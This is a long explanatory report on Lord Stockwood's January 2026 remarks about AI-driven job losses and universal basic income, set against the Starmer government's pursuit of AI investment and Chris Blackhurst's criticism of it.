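# Lord Stockwood's Warning on AI Job Losses and the Starmer Government's Pursuit of AI Investment

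## What the investment minister said in January 2026

Lord Stockwood, the British investment minister from September 2025 to July 2026, was responsible for attracting investment from companies and funds to the United Kingdom. In late January 2026 he told the Financial Times that artificial intelligence (AI) would eliminate some industries and that their workers would need help, perhaps through a universal basic income. At the time, Keir Starmer's Labour government was courting AI companies as a source of growth. In The Independent, the columnist Chris Blackhurst argued that Starmer was welcoming the investment and ignoring the job losses it would bring.

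Under a universal basic income (UBI), the state regularly pays every person the same amount of cash, with no means test and no duty to work. eWeek's *Universal Basic Income Could Help Cushion UK Workers From AI Job Losses* (2026) reports that supporters want a safety net for periods of economic disruption, while critics point to the cost and the effect on people's incentive to work. Britain has debated the idea for years but has never adopted it nationally. According to HRreview's *Universal basic income discussed as AI raises job-loss fears*, the most prominent recent trial was a Welsh scheme that began in 2022 and paid only young people leaving care.

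### The minister and his post

Jason Stockwood grew up on a council estate in Grimsby, a fishing port on the east coast of England, and made his career in internet companies. He worked at Lastminute.com, Travelocity and Match.com, and then ran Simply Business, which sells insurance online to small firms. He oversaw its sale to the American insurer Travelers in 2017, for £400m according to Eastern Eye's *UK may consider universal basic income as AI disrupts jobs*. He also became a technology investor, and City AM's October 2025 interview *Investment minister Jason Stockwood* reports that he had stakes in more than 100 start-ups. He put his own money into AI too, by investing in Beam, an AI company that works in social services.

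Stockwood was not a career politician. He had stood as Labour's candidate for mayor of Greater Lincolnshire in May 2025 and lost to Reform UK, Nigel Farage's party. He told City AM that he had been "moaning" about how few politicians had real business experience, and that Starmer's team "called my bluff and offered me a job". He replaced Poppy Gustafsson, a former chief executive of the cybersecurity company Darktrace, who had resigned after less than a year. Starmer gave him a seat in the House of Lords so that he could serve as a minister.

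The government's official biography, *Lord Stockwood*, says he held office from 6 September 2025 to 21 July 2026, in a joint post at the Department for Business and Trade and the Treasury. The government's page for the role, *Minister of State (Minister for Investment)*, lists his duties as the Office for Investment (the unit that deals with large investors), investor relations, investment events, making sure that promised investment arrived, and a seat on the board of GREAT, the campaign that promotes Britain abroad. The list does not include welfare payments or AI policy. The Department for Work and Pensions ran benefits, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led on AI. Stockwood therefore had no power to introduce a UBI, although he could talk about one.

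Stockwood's warning drew attention because of his position. Many others were warning about AI and work that January. Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, had spoken of a possible "new era of mass unemployment". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay in the same week predicting "unusually painful" disruption. Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that governments and businesses would have to support displaced workers or risk civil unrest. Stockwood, however, was responsible for promoting investment in the UK. In October he had described the country to City AM as the best place in the world to invest, citing its legal system, its skills and its record of technological innovation, and the article doesn't mention AI or lost jobs. An investment minister has good reason not to talk about industries disappearing,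 so his willingness to do so suggests that he took the risk seriously. It is much weaker evidence about the labour market itself, because in the published quotations he didn't name an industry, give a date or estimate how many jobs would go.

### The interview

*Universal basic income needed to cushion blow from AI job losses*, a forum copy of the Financial Times report, quotes Stockwood describing the changes that AI would bring to society as "bumpy". He said there would have "to be some sort of concessionary arrangement with jobs that go immediately", and that the government would need to think carefully about "how we soft-land those industries that go away". He mentioned doing this through "some sort of" UBI and "some sort of life-long mechanism as well so people can retrain". When the newspaper asked whether colleagues in government were also considering the need for a UBI, he replied,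 "People are definitely talking about it." The report added that UBI was not official policy.

He also said the workforce was one of his reasons for taking the job, because he wanted to make sure that somebody was preparing for rapid change.

Most of his other remarks were typical of an investment minister. MEXC's *UK minister supports UBI amid rising AI-related job losses* (2026), a cryptocurrency exchange's repost of an article that paraphrases more of the interview, reports that he had just come from Davos, where he had been urging investors to choose Britain. He called the country "a safe haven" compared with the political turmoil elsewhere and described American investors as "shell-shocked" by Donald Trump's tariff threats over Greenland. He also said that the government had to do better at showing ordinary people what they would gain from its growth plans and trade deals. In that remark,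 as in the one about jobs, he was worrying about people who hear that investment is good for the country but see no benefit themselves.

### Jobs that go and jobs that come

Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, also spoke about AI and jobs that week, in a speech on 28 January. She conceded that "some jobs will go" and noted early concern about entry-level posts in finance and law, but said AI would create more jobs than it removed. Whether this contradicts Stockwood's statement depends on what each minister was counting.

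Stockwood was talking about displaced workers, people who lose their jobs because of a change in technology or trade rather than their own conduct. Kendall's forecast concerned net job loss, which is the number of jobs that a given group of employers cuts or leaves unfilled over a given period, minus the number it creates. Suppose a group of insurers cuts 100 posts in a year because software now does the work, leaves 20 vacancies unfilled and creates 70 new roles. The net loss is 50 jobs. If the insurers had created 150 roles, there would have been a net gain of 30, but the same 100 people would still have lost their jobs. Kendall could therefore be right about the total and Stockwood right that some people would need rescuing. Kendall also promised help, saying that the government would not leave people and communities "to cope on their own".

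Which employers the figure covers matters as much as the fact that it is a net figure. Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*, a Fortune article, cites research by the bank Morgan Stanley that put Britain's net job losses from AI at 8% over twelve months, but does not specify which employers were included. The figure cannot mean 8% of all British jobs, because the country has more than 30 million of them and a loss on that scale would have put well over two million people out of work in a year.

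Much of the alarm about London and the finance industry rests on another measure, AI exposure, which is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. High exposure does not necessarily mean that a job will disappear. A solicitor's job is highly exposed if AI lets her draft a contract in half the time. Her firm might then employ fewer solicitors, or it might charge less and take on more clients. The exposure score is the same in either case.

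### A concession or a basic income

Stockwood's two descriptions of the help he had in mind do not fit together well. A "concessionary arrangement with jobs that go immediately" is targeted. It would support people from the time their jobs disappeared, and would presumably end once they had found other work or finished retraining. The phrase about giving industries a soft landing also suggests temporary help.

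A UBI, by contrast, goes to everyone, whether or not AI has affected their work, and continues indefinitely. If software replaced an insurance claims handler earning £30,000, the state might replace a good part of her salary for a year under a concessionary arrangement. Under a UBI she would get the same payment as her former manager, and the same payment she got before losing her job. It would give her something to fall back on, but it would not compensate her specifically for her loss. A payment large enough to help her much would cost the state far more than a concessionary arrangement, because everyone else would receive it too. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, which researches tax and spending, estimates that even a UBI set at the basic benefit rate would cost over £200bn a year.

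From his wording, Stockwood seems to have meant a targeted payment rather than a universal one. He said "some sort of" UBI, tied it to particular industries, and mentioned retraining alongside it. People also use the term UBI loosely. Rogelberg counts 163 American programmes as pilots of universal basic income, although the recipients in such pilots are usually people on low incomes. "Some sort of UBI" could easily mean temporary cash payments, with few conditions, to people whose jobs have disappeared. However, Stockwood had earlier talked about how to pay for a UBI, which suggests that he had given some thought to a universal one.

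### The levy and the worry about inequality

That earlier idea was a windfall levy, a special tax on technology companies' unusually high profits, to fund UBI payments. In *Universal basic income backed by Labour minister*, a report for the broadcaster GB News, O'Donnell (2026) quotes Stockwood explaining his reasoning. Stockwood accepted that AI could raise productivity and create wealth, but his more immediate fear was that it "just embeds inequality" and enriches a very small group "because they control the capital and the technologies". This concern is about ownership, so it would apply even if Kendall's forecast came true and total employment rose.

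Rogelberg also uses this quotation in connection with the levy. Neither article says when or where Stockwood said it, and both present the levy as something he had suggested before, so they don't support treating it as a proposal he made as a serving minister in January 2026. His conduct in office is further evidence against that reading. According to MEXC, he spent his first week as a minister apologising for things he had said before he joined the government, and he had not repeated his earlier calls for higher taxes on wealth. He still criticised people who make their money and go straight to a tax adviser to find the lowest rate, saying that "we don't want those people in this country".

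The levy would have been an awkward policy for him to promote. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Rogelberg that taxing the companies that benefit from AI would slow its adoption, which she considered an advantage because it would give workers more time to find other jobs. An investment minister would have to explain that slowdown to the companies he was trying to attract. A one-off tax on past profits need not change what a company does next, but investors who have seen one windfall levy may well expect another.

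### How the remark became a policy under review

The newspaper described a UBI as "needed" in its headline and opened its report with talks inside government about introducing one. Both claims went further than Stockwood's own words. Other outlets made stronger claims as they rewrote the story. By mid-morning on 29 January, O'Donnell had reported that Stockwood confirmed the government was "actively discussing" introducing the benefit, under a headline that called UBI "backed by Labour minister". MEXC described the unnamed people in the quotation as "senior government figures". Rogelberg wrote on 1 February that the government was "weighing" a UBI, while the Fortune headline described the minister as calling for one. Eastern Eye was more careful, reporting that the UK could "one day consider" the idea, which ministers had discussed but not adopted.

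All of these rest on the same few sentences. "People are definitely talking about it" shows that Stockwood had heard colleagues discuss the subject. He did not identify the colleagues or their departments, and people in government discuss many ideas that never become policy. If a department had been formally considering a UBI, one would expect some sign of it, such as an official in charge, a cost estimate or a consultation. The published quotations mention no such sign.

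In July 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions had told Parliament, in answer to a question, that it was not considering a UBI. That was two months before Stockwood took office and six months before the interview, so it does not rule out discussion of the idea by January. But it was the last public position of the department that would have to run such a scheme, and Stockwood did not claim that the position had changed. The articles by Rogelberg, O'Donnell and Eastern Eye carry no response to his remarks from Downing Street or the Treasury. The closest thing to a government answer in the coverage was Kendall's speech the same week, and the passages the newspapers quoted from it promised support without mentioning a basic income.

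In the interview, Stockwood also backed Starmer to lead Labour into the next general election. He called Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester and the subject of constant leadership speculation, "brilliant", but said the country needed stability. Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026, and Stockwood left the government the next day. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that by 22 July the new administration was facing an urgent question in the Lords about its decision to break up DSIT.

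## The Starmer government's case for courting AI investment

By the time Stockwood gave his interview, Starmer's government had spent a year seeking investment from AI companies. Ministers believed that AI would change British jobs whether or not they welcomed it, and that the country would do better if it hosted the technology and used it early. The policy began with the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor as technology secretary. Starmer accepted all 50 of Clifford's recommendations when he launched the plan on 13 January 2025.

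### The argument

The government's case starts from the claim that Britain can't stop AI from spreading. Starmer put this most plainly in June 2026, in *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026*, when he said the country had three options: ignore AI and hope for the best, remove the guardrails and accept the consequences, or back British technology companies while making sure that working people shared the rewards. He chose the third, but it could cover very different policies, including a tax on the companies, so his choice settled little about what displaced workers would receive.

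Ministers then argued that countries gain by hosting AI and by adopting it. Clifford predicted that hosts would gain faster growth, new uses for old industrial sites and ownership of important assets, and that data centres would bring jobs and new service businesses. He put the gain from adoption much higher, at an extra £400bn for the British economy by 2030, as workers became more productive and companies developed new products. Ministers seldom mentioned tax directly, but growth raises the tax revenue that funds public services, and Kyle wrote in his foreword to the plan that those services depend on growth.

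Hosting data centres and adopting AI bring separate gains, and the £400bn comes from adoption. A solicitor in Leeds can draft contracts with an AI model running in Virginia, and her firm gets the productivity gain without a data centre in Yorkshire. The case for hosting therefore depends on other benefits. Clifford named several, including secure access to computing power in a crisis and the researchers and entrepreneurs that computing power attracts. Kendall made a similar distinction in her January 2026 speech, saying Britain shouldn't try to beat the United States or China at building the most or the biggest data centres, but should aim to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country.

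On this view, Britain would lose the jobs anyway if it held back. For example, if a British insurer refused to use AI while a rival in Dublin used it to halve the cost of handling a claim, the British insurer would lose customers and then staff, and any new technical jobs would appear in Dublin. Ministers didn't work through an example like this. Starmer came closest in his launch speech, *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), when he said that investors and entrepreneurs were choosing where to settle and that "a battle for the jobs of tomorrow" was already under way. The reasoning is persuasive for insurance, software and other services that companies sell across borders. It is much weaker for a council call centre, which has no foreign competitor.

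Clifford tied these points together with what he called an "asymmetric bet". He did not claim to know how far AI would advance, but he concluded that investing too little was riskier than investing too much. If progress slowed, he argued, Britain would still benefit from today's AI tools and from the computers and skilled people it had paid for. If progress continued, others would make the decisions about the science and work of a country with no stake in AI. His argument is stronger because private companies were to pay for most of the data centres, so they would bear most of the loss if demand was lower than expected.

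But the bet compares outcomes for the country as a whole, and an insurance clerk could lose her job even if the country wins it. Clifford wrote that AI would replace some jobs and change many others, and that "an unknown number will be created", but he did not promise enough new jobs to make up for those lost.

The government planned to help workers affected by AI through training, an approach Starmer had already favoured as leader of the opposition. UKTN (2023), a technology news site, reported him saying in June 2023 that he was "not attracted to universal basic income" (UBI) and would put his energy into retraining workers for other jobs. In government he set a target of training 7.5 million workers in AI skills by 2030, which ministers raised to 10 million in January 2026 under a scheme called AI Skills Boost. Stockwood's suggestion of "some sort of" UBI therefore departed from the prime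 minister's publicly stated preference.

### Growth Zones and public computing

Building a data centre requires land, planning permission and a very large supply of electricity, and a grid connection can take years. Clifford proposed AI Growth Zones to shorten the wait. In these areas, the government speeds up planning decisions and access to power for data centres. He suggested placing them in former industrial towns and on the Scottish coast, where energy capacity already existed, and starting with a government-owned site at Culham in Oxfordshire.

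By January 2026 there were five zones: Culham, one in north-east England, one in Lanarkshire in Scotland, and two in Wales. In a letter (UK government, 2025), the technology secretary named Microsoft and the American developer Vantage as partners in the South Wales zone and wrote that there was "no path to growth without tech and AI front and centre". Data centres in the Scottish and north-eastern zones were to get electricity discounts, and the government set up a delivery unit to help developers in the first zones with power and planning.

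Each zone also comes with £5m for the people who live nearby, to support local skills and the use of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres* (2025), a written answer to Parliament by the junior DSIT minister Kanishka Narayan. That comes to £25m across the five zones, less than a thousandth of the private investment that the government attributed to them.

Alongside the private data centres, the government was buying its own computers. It runs the AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power that researchers and start-ups can use for free, and it promised to make the pool 20 times larger by 2030. The University of Bristol switched on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in July 2025. Ministers also planned a sixfold expansion at Cambridge and committed £750m to a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The government's Sovereign AI Unit had up to £500m to invest in and support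 British AI companies. Clifford expected publicly controlled computing to be the smallest part of what Britain used, so the plan depended on foreign companies spending money to set up or expand in the UK.

### The agreement with the United States

In September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit, the British and American governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, nuclear power and quantum computing. American companies announced large investments in Britain the same week. These were not part of the agreement, although people often speak of the two as one thing. The memorandum of understanding published by the White House creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to spend anything. It was to take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade deal.

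That condition became important in mid-December, when the United States suspended the agreement. British officials said the Americans had pushed for concessions in areas of trade unrelated to technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) reported that the Americans were frustrated with British rules on food and industrial goods, and that Britain wanted to resume talks quickly.

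Hugh Milward of Microsoft told a UK Parliament committee that the agreement had been "helpful in focusing our attention", and put the company's latest investment in the context of nearly 45 years of investing in Britain. His answer suggests that the agreement helped Microsoft organise or speed up its plans, but he did not go so far as to say that the money would have gone elsewhere without it.

The two governments also described the agreement in ways that are hard to reconcile. Starmer had said that some countries would make AI breakthroughs and export them while others bought them, and that Britain should be an "AI maker" rather than an "AI taker". In the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States was "exporting its world-class tech stack". By Starmer's definition, a country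 that fills its data centres with American chips and models is a taker. British companies did have a part in the projects. The cloud company Nscale was to deploy many of the chips, and Nvidia's newest products use chip designs by the British company Arm. But the Sovereign AI Unit's £500m was small beside the £22bn that Microsoft alone had announced.

### What the companies promised

The main commitments come from Starmer's launch speech and two UK government press releases, *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* (September 2025) and *Prime Delivery For Britain* (June 2025, on Amazon).

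| Company | Announced | Sum | What it covers | Jobs attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | June 2025 | £40bn, 2025 to 2027 | Warehouses, offices, film studios, staff pay and part of an £8bn data-centre plan | 4,000 at two warehouses; 14,000 a year supported by the data-centre plan |
| Microsoft | September 2025 | £22bn over four years | AI infrastructure and running costs | No figure |
| Vantage and Nscale | January 2025 | £12bn and £2bn | Data centres | 12,000 between them |
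| Blackstone | By January 2025 | £10bn, projected | Data-centre campus in Northumberland | No separate figure |
| Google | September 2025 | £5bn over two years | Data centre in Hertfordshire, research and engineering | 8,250 a year at UK businesses |
| CoreWeave | September 2025 | £1.5bn | AI data centres and their operation | No figure |
| Salesforce | September 2025 | £1.4bn, to 2030 | Its UK business, including new research teams | No figure |

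The government valued the September announcements at £31bn, about 70% of it from Microsoft. It described the money as coming from American technology companies, but the pledges it listed add up to £31bn only if they include more than £1bn from AI Pathfinder, a UK-based company.

Amazon's £40bn is the largest figure in the table and the one most likely to mislead. At most a fifth of it was for data centres. Amazon also listed four new warehouses, new delivery stations, two office buildings in London, a film studio, television and film productions, and pay and training for its staff. Asian Trader (2025), a magazine for shopkeepers, reported that the total included employees' salaries. Amazon has more than 75,000 employees in Britain, and at £30,000 each their pay would exceed £2bn a year, most of which the company would have spent anyway. Still, Amazon was probably increasing its spending,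 since the new plan averages over £13bn a year and the company put its British investment over the previous ten years at more than £75bn, or about £7.5bn a year.

The £8bn for data centres was also an older commitment, which Fortune (2024) reported in September 2024, when Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, said it marked "the start of the economic revival". Part of it was then included in the £40bn in June 2025. In September 2025 the government cited it again, saying Amazon had announced it "earlier this year". Adding up the press releases therefore counts some of this money more than once.

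The £40bn was Amazon's own investment plan, which Starmer welcomed after meeting Andy Jassy, the company's chief executive. Neither Amazon nor the government described it as a contract. Amazon had also joined the government's partnership to train workers in AI skills. In March 2026, Narayan's *Government Departments* (2026) listed the companies that had signed an AI memorandum with the government: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Cohere and Anthropic. Amazon was not among them. The government described its memorandum with OpenAI as voluntary and not legally binding.

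Elon Musk's companies do not appear on that list or the September 2025 list of investors, and neither list contains evidence of an AI investment deal between Musk and the government. Blackhurst's column *Musk and Bezos have given Starmer a worrying glimpse* is about Tesla's robots and Amazon's redundancies. It mentions no agreement between Starmer and either man, though its headline might suggest one. Kendall mentioned Musk in her January speech to say that she had stood up to him over sexualised deepfakes made with Grok, his company's chatbot.

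### Money pledged, money spent and jobs counted

Ministers could quote a company's planned spending on the day it was announced, and they kept a running total of these pledges. In January 2025 Starmer said the government had attracted more than £25bn of AI investment since taking office. By September the figure was £44bn, not including the £31bn from the state visit.

The government kept no comparable record of what the companies then spent. The Next Web (2026) reported that DSIT had admitted it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments", and that the government had issued a press release about an unsigned £1.9bn contract with Nscale. In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, giving the price of British industrial electricity as a reason. The data-centre project with Nscale and Nvidia had been one of the main announcements of the state visit. When asked about AI investment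 later that month, Narayan replied that such decisions were "a matter for private companies" and that the government was still working with OpenAI (*AI Growth Zones*, 2026).

Some of the promised investment did get built. Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, in Hertfordshire, when it announced its £5bn investment. A paused project could still go ahead, and large construction projects often run late. But without a record of spending, ministers could not show how much of the total had arrived. Stockwood's duties included making sure that promised investment arrived.

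The job figures are even harder to interpret because they count different things. Amazon's 4,000 warehouse jobs are specific positions, while its 14,000 data-centre jobs are an estimate of the full-time work supported each year at other companies in the supply chain. The same electrician could account for one of those jobs in every year of the plan, and might have found other work without it. Google's 8,250 is also an annual figure for jobs at other businesses. These figures leave out jobs that AI removes elsewhere in the economy, so they don't measure the net effect on employment.

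Even the totals that ministers gave in the same week differ. On 28 January, Kendall credited four Growth Zones with £100bn of investment and more than 10,000 jobs. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), a progress report published the next day, listed five zones, £28.2bn and more than 15,000 jobs. Investment per job is about £10m on Kendall's figures and less than £2m on the report's.

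Kendall's figure was most likely the maximum that the zones might attract over many years. Navigator had reported that the north-eastern zone alone might draw up to £30bn, more than the progress report gave for all five. The government did not explain either figure in the speech or the report.

Both job totals are small compared with total employment in Britain. Natasha Lomas, writing in The New World, noted that the government expected only about 7,600 jobs from the investments announced around the state visit, and thought this unsurprising because data centres employ few permanent staff. Ministers could reply that the new jobs would come mainly from companies using AI, and that data centres only make this easier. That is reasonable, but the government's case then depends on jobs other than those in its press releases.

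The progress report's best-known claim is that the government had met its commitments on 38 of the plan's 50 actions. This is a fair measure of how much work officials had done. They had opened Isambard-AI, published guidelines on preparing public data for AI, and introduced AI to help read a third of the National Health Service's chest X-rays. But the actions are mostly things for the government to do, such as launching a programme, and they set no target for employment. A zone could count as progress before anyone had built anything in it, and the report listed taking the zones "from designation to delivery" among the work still ahead. The next phase of the Sovereign AI Unit wasn't due to start until April.

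### What ministers said about lost jobs

Starmer made his best-known remark on the subject in June 2025, when he opened London Tech Week, an annual industry conference. The Next Web's *Starmer tells UK to 'push past' AI job fears* (2025) contrasted the speech with warnings from inside the industry. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, who runs the Swedish payments company Klarna, said AI had helped it shrink from 5,500 staff to 3,000 and that he feared a recession as office jobs disappeared. Dario Amodei had said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years.

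The full text, *Prime Minister's remarks at London Tech Week 2025*, gives a slightly different impression from the headline. Starmer described a social worker who used AI to cut her paperwork, and he said such tools "make us more human". He acknowledged that some people worried about AI taking their jobs, then told his audience that "this debate has been had many times. We need to push past it." Later he called social fear a far greater challenge for the adoption of AI than regulation. He treated people's fear of losing their jobs mainly as an obstacle to the spread of AI, and he gave no evidence that it was mistaken. He did not deny that jobs would be lost, however, and he announced the plan to train 7.5 million workers in the same speech.

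Kendall was more direct in January 2026. Most of *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (2026), the government's official text, is about winning the AI race. She compared AI policy to Britain's Olympic funding, which gave the most money to the sports with the best chance of medals, and named the life sciences, financial services, defence, robotics and clean energy as industries to back. She also extended the worry about jobs beyond graduates' first jobs to workers in shops and hospitality and, as robots improved, to many others, including public servants.

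She said "I want to level with the public", admitted that some jobs would go, and added that "others will be created in their place." She said change was inevitable but its consequences were not, and promised that the government would support people "through the jobs transition". It would aim to make AI boost jobs and growth, help workers adapt, and protect communities from the mistakes of past industrial change. She announced the AI and the Future of Work Unit, a cross-government team to study AI's effect on jobs and advise on policy, and said that the CBI and the TUC, the main employers' and trade union bodies, would take part. She also announced the higher training target and £27m to help people, women in particular, into entry-level technology jobs.

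Newspapers quoted two promises, a net gain in jobs and help in coping with the change, that are missing from the official text of the speech. Civil servants remove party-political passages before they publish a minister's speech. They marked one such cut just before a promise of support in the published text, so the minister may well have made the promise of help there. The published version's closest statement to a forecast is "We know that AI will create more good jobs." This could mean more jobs than AI destroys, or only some additional good jobs, which almost nobody disputes.

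Her evidence was thin on either reading. In the published speech, she did not estimate how many jobs would be lost or created, or set a period for comparing them. She named the Growth Zones, Newcastle and Bristol as places where AI was already creating work, but the jobs in the zones were largely still to come. She cited the software firm Sage in Newcastle and the chip designer Graphcore in Bristol without saying how many people either had hired because of AI. Her story about a primary school teacher who saved the equivalent of 30 days a year on lesson planning shows AI changing a job, but not how it affects the number of teachers.

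She also appealed to history, saying that new technologies always remove some jobs and create others. This is her best argument, because the economies that industrialised did go on to employ far more people. But it is less comforting if AI is, as she described it, "an Industrial Revolution in a decade". The first one took generations, so some workers could retire from a dying trade while their children learned a different one. A claims handler who loses her job at 45 needs to find work within months that she can reach and learn to do.

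Starmer had changed his tone by the time he returned to London Tech Week in June 2026. He said that 1.7 million workers had received AI training and conceded that "we can't know exactly where AI will cause disruption". A year earlier he had told the industry to push past the debate about jobs, but now he said people had to see the benefits in their own communities "for any of it to carry consent".

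## Chris Blackhurst's criticism, claim by claim

Blackhurst wrote his column at the end of January 2026, while Starmer was visiting China. It carries a photograph of the prime minister in Shanghai on 30 January and is written as though he were still abroad, so it probably appeared on 30 or 31 January, two or three days after Kendall's speech. Blackhurst imagined Starmer turning "puce" as he read Stockwood's remarks on UBI, after days of trying not to upset his hosts in one of the world's centres of AI development.

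Blackhurst had been writing about the subject for months. In July 2025, in *The era of a universal basic income has just got closer*, he wrote that automation was a more pressing problem for the government than the tax rise many people blamed for growing unemployment (Blackhurst, 2025). That autumn, in *Companies are told to stop hiring humans*, he accused politicians of "sleepwalking" into disaster and asked whether Starmer understood the danger. He admitted that he almost hoped the AI investment bubble would burst, because a crash might at least slow the job losses.

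### The argument

Blackhurst doesn't number his claims, but they fit together like this:

1. The evidence on AI and jobs all points towards losses.
2. Starmer ignores that evidence, at least in public.
3. The AI investment and deals he welcomes make further redundancies and unfilled posts more likely.
4. The United States and China are driving the technology, so Britain can't count on a share of the gains.
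5. People in government are discussing a UBI, which shows that some of them don't expect new jobs to replace the old ones.
6. Britain therefore needs a policy for the downside, and Starmer should say what it is before it is too late.

Blackhurst and the government disagree about whether AI was already causing a net loss of jobs in Britain, whether AI investment adds to the losses, and whether ministers had a plan that would support displaced workers. His column has too little evidence to settle any of these questions. He cites a Morgan Stanley survey, anecdotes about graduates who can't find work, two warnings from well-known people, and the examples of Tesla and Amazon.

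Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, and Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon, appear in the headline, but Blackhurst's text mentions only their companies, as examples of where AI leads. He could have strengthened his case by noting that Starmer had welcomed Amazon's £40bn British investment plan seven months earlier, which would have shown the prime minister courting an employer that was now cutting office staff. He would still have needed to show that AI caused the cuts and that some of them were in Britain.

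### Tesla's robots

On 28 January Tesla announced that it would stop making its Model S and Model X electric cars and use their factory space in Fremont, California, to build a humanoid robot called Optimus. Blackhurst argued that people who had been making climate-friendly cars would now make machines that put other workers, "and perhaps them", out of a job.

Blackhurst described the switch correctly, but Tesla also had ordinary commercial reasons for it. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was losing ground to Chinese makers of electric cars, and Assembly Magazine reported that its revenue fell by 3% in 2025, the first annual fall in its history. According to the City of Fremont's *Fremont Tesla Factory Chosen as Location for Optimus Manufacturing Line* (2026), Tesla had said that nobody would lose their job because of the refit and that the workforce might grow. The plant would keep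 making the Model 3 and Model Y, which account for most of its output. CoStar reported that Musk also said he would add workers there. Blackhurst offers no evidence against these statements, though they are an employer's promises, relayed by a city that was delighted to have the factory, and don't prove that everyone kept their job.

His larger worry was that the robots might replace people elsewhere, which depends on what the robots can do. On Tesla's mid-2026 earnings call, Musk said that no humanoid robot could yet do general tasks, and that the impressive demonstrations online were pre-programmed or remote controlled. He expected Optimus to be the first that could. By the time of the call, according to Tesla's second-quarter filing, the company had removed the old car lines and begun building the new line.

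Early production of Optimus had started by October. Owens (2026) reported in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that Musk planned to ship robots to customers in 2027, at first for industrial work. The line could eventually make a million a year, though Musk thought reaching that rate would take a year or more. Blackhurst was right to take the project seriously. But nine months after his column, Tesla was still preparing its first customer shipments, so Optimus can't explain any jobs already lost in Britain.

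### Amazon's redundancies

On 28 January, Amazon announced that it would cut about 16,000 corporate jobs, on top of 14,000 in October 2025. Blackhurst conceded that AI was not behind all of the cuts but insisted that it was behind some. He mentioned that Amazon was also closing grocery stores and scrapping its palm-scanning payment system.

In her January message to staff (Amazon, 2026), Beth Galetti, the head of human resources, gave the reasons for the cuts as "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy". She did not mention AI as a cause. She wrote that Amazon would keep hiring in important areas and did not plan to announce broad cuts every few months, though each team would continue to make adjustments.

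Galetti's message in October, when Amazon cut the 14,000 posts, had been different. She raised the question of why a company that was doing well would cut staff, and answered that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet and that Amazon needed to be "organized more leanly" to keep up. She also wrote of moving resources into the company's "biggest bets". In those passages she did not say that software now did the work of the people who were leaving, but AI can lead to job losses in other ways. A company might cut managers to launch AI products faster, or trim its payroll to help pay for data centres.

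Rogelberg noted that Amazon had said its earlier cuts were not about AI. But the German broadcaster DW reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had predicted in the summer of 2025 that greater use of AI would mean fewer corporate jobs. DW also pointed out that Amazon had recruited heavily during the pandemic, which offers another explanation for some of the cuts. The 30,000 posts were about 2% of Amazon's workforce of more than 1.5 million, but a much higher share of its office jobs, because most employees work in warehouses.

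Blackhurst's one clear mistake was to write that "Project Dawn" was Amazon's internal name for the advancement of AI, and to list it beside Optimus as one of the exciting-sounding projects that occupy boardrooms. Bloomberg's *Amazon Sends Premature Layoff Email to Workers Fearing Big Cuts* (2026) reports that a senior vice president's email about the redundancies went out too early, on the evening before the announcement, with an invitation to a meeting titled "Project Dawn". IBTimes UK's *Amazon's 'Sorry You Lost Your Job' Email Arrived Before Anyone Told Workers* identifies the name as the codename for the layoff programme. It is therefore not evidence that AI caused the cuts. The email referred to colleagues in the United States, Canada and Costa Rica, and Blackhurst gives no figure for Amazon's British staff.

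Amazon expects AI to shrink its office workforce and has begun to shrink it, partly for other reasons. By January Blackhurst was writing that the evidence all pointed one way, but he had been more cautious in his autumn column. There he called AI a "convenient catch-all" for layoffs and described the first 14,000 as a "mere blip" beside Amazon's total workforce. He also mentioned research from Yale and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, which suggested that jobs would not vanish overnight.

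### The warnings from Khan and Dimon

Sadiq Khan gave his warning on 15 January at the annual London Government Dinner at Mansion House. The City of London Corporation's *City of London's Global Success Depends on Strong Links Across the Capital* (2026) includes a statement in which he called the likely effect of AI on the capital's labour market "nothing short of colossal". The Independent's *Sadiq Khan warns AI could become ‘weapon of mass destruction of jobs’* has the fullest extracts from the speech. Khan said that nobody yet knew what course the technology would take. It could transform public services and raise productivity if people used it responsibly, but it could bring mass unemployment if they used it "recklessly". Blackhurst quoted the warning of mass unemployment but left out the condition that AI be used recklessly.

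Khan also announced free AI training and a taskforce on jobs, which reported in July. According to the Mayor of London's *Mayor backs £30m investment to help London shape the future of work* (2026), the taskforce concluded that a "jobs apocalypse" was not inevitable. It found that just over half of London's employment was in occupations with relatively high AI exposure but an above-average capacity to adapt. About 600,000 Londoners worked in occupations with higher exposure and a lower capacity to adapt, mostly clerical and administrative. Women held a disproportionate share of these jobs, which tended to pay less than the London average.

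Martha Lane-Fox, who chaired it, thought a "quieter drift" towards fewer entry-level jobs and weaker careers was more likely than a sudden shock. Such a drift is close to what Blackhurst meant by "non-hirings", and is much harder to see than a redundancy announcement. Khan himself now complained that the debate was too polarised, with some people predicting mass unemployment.

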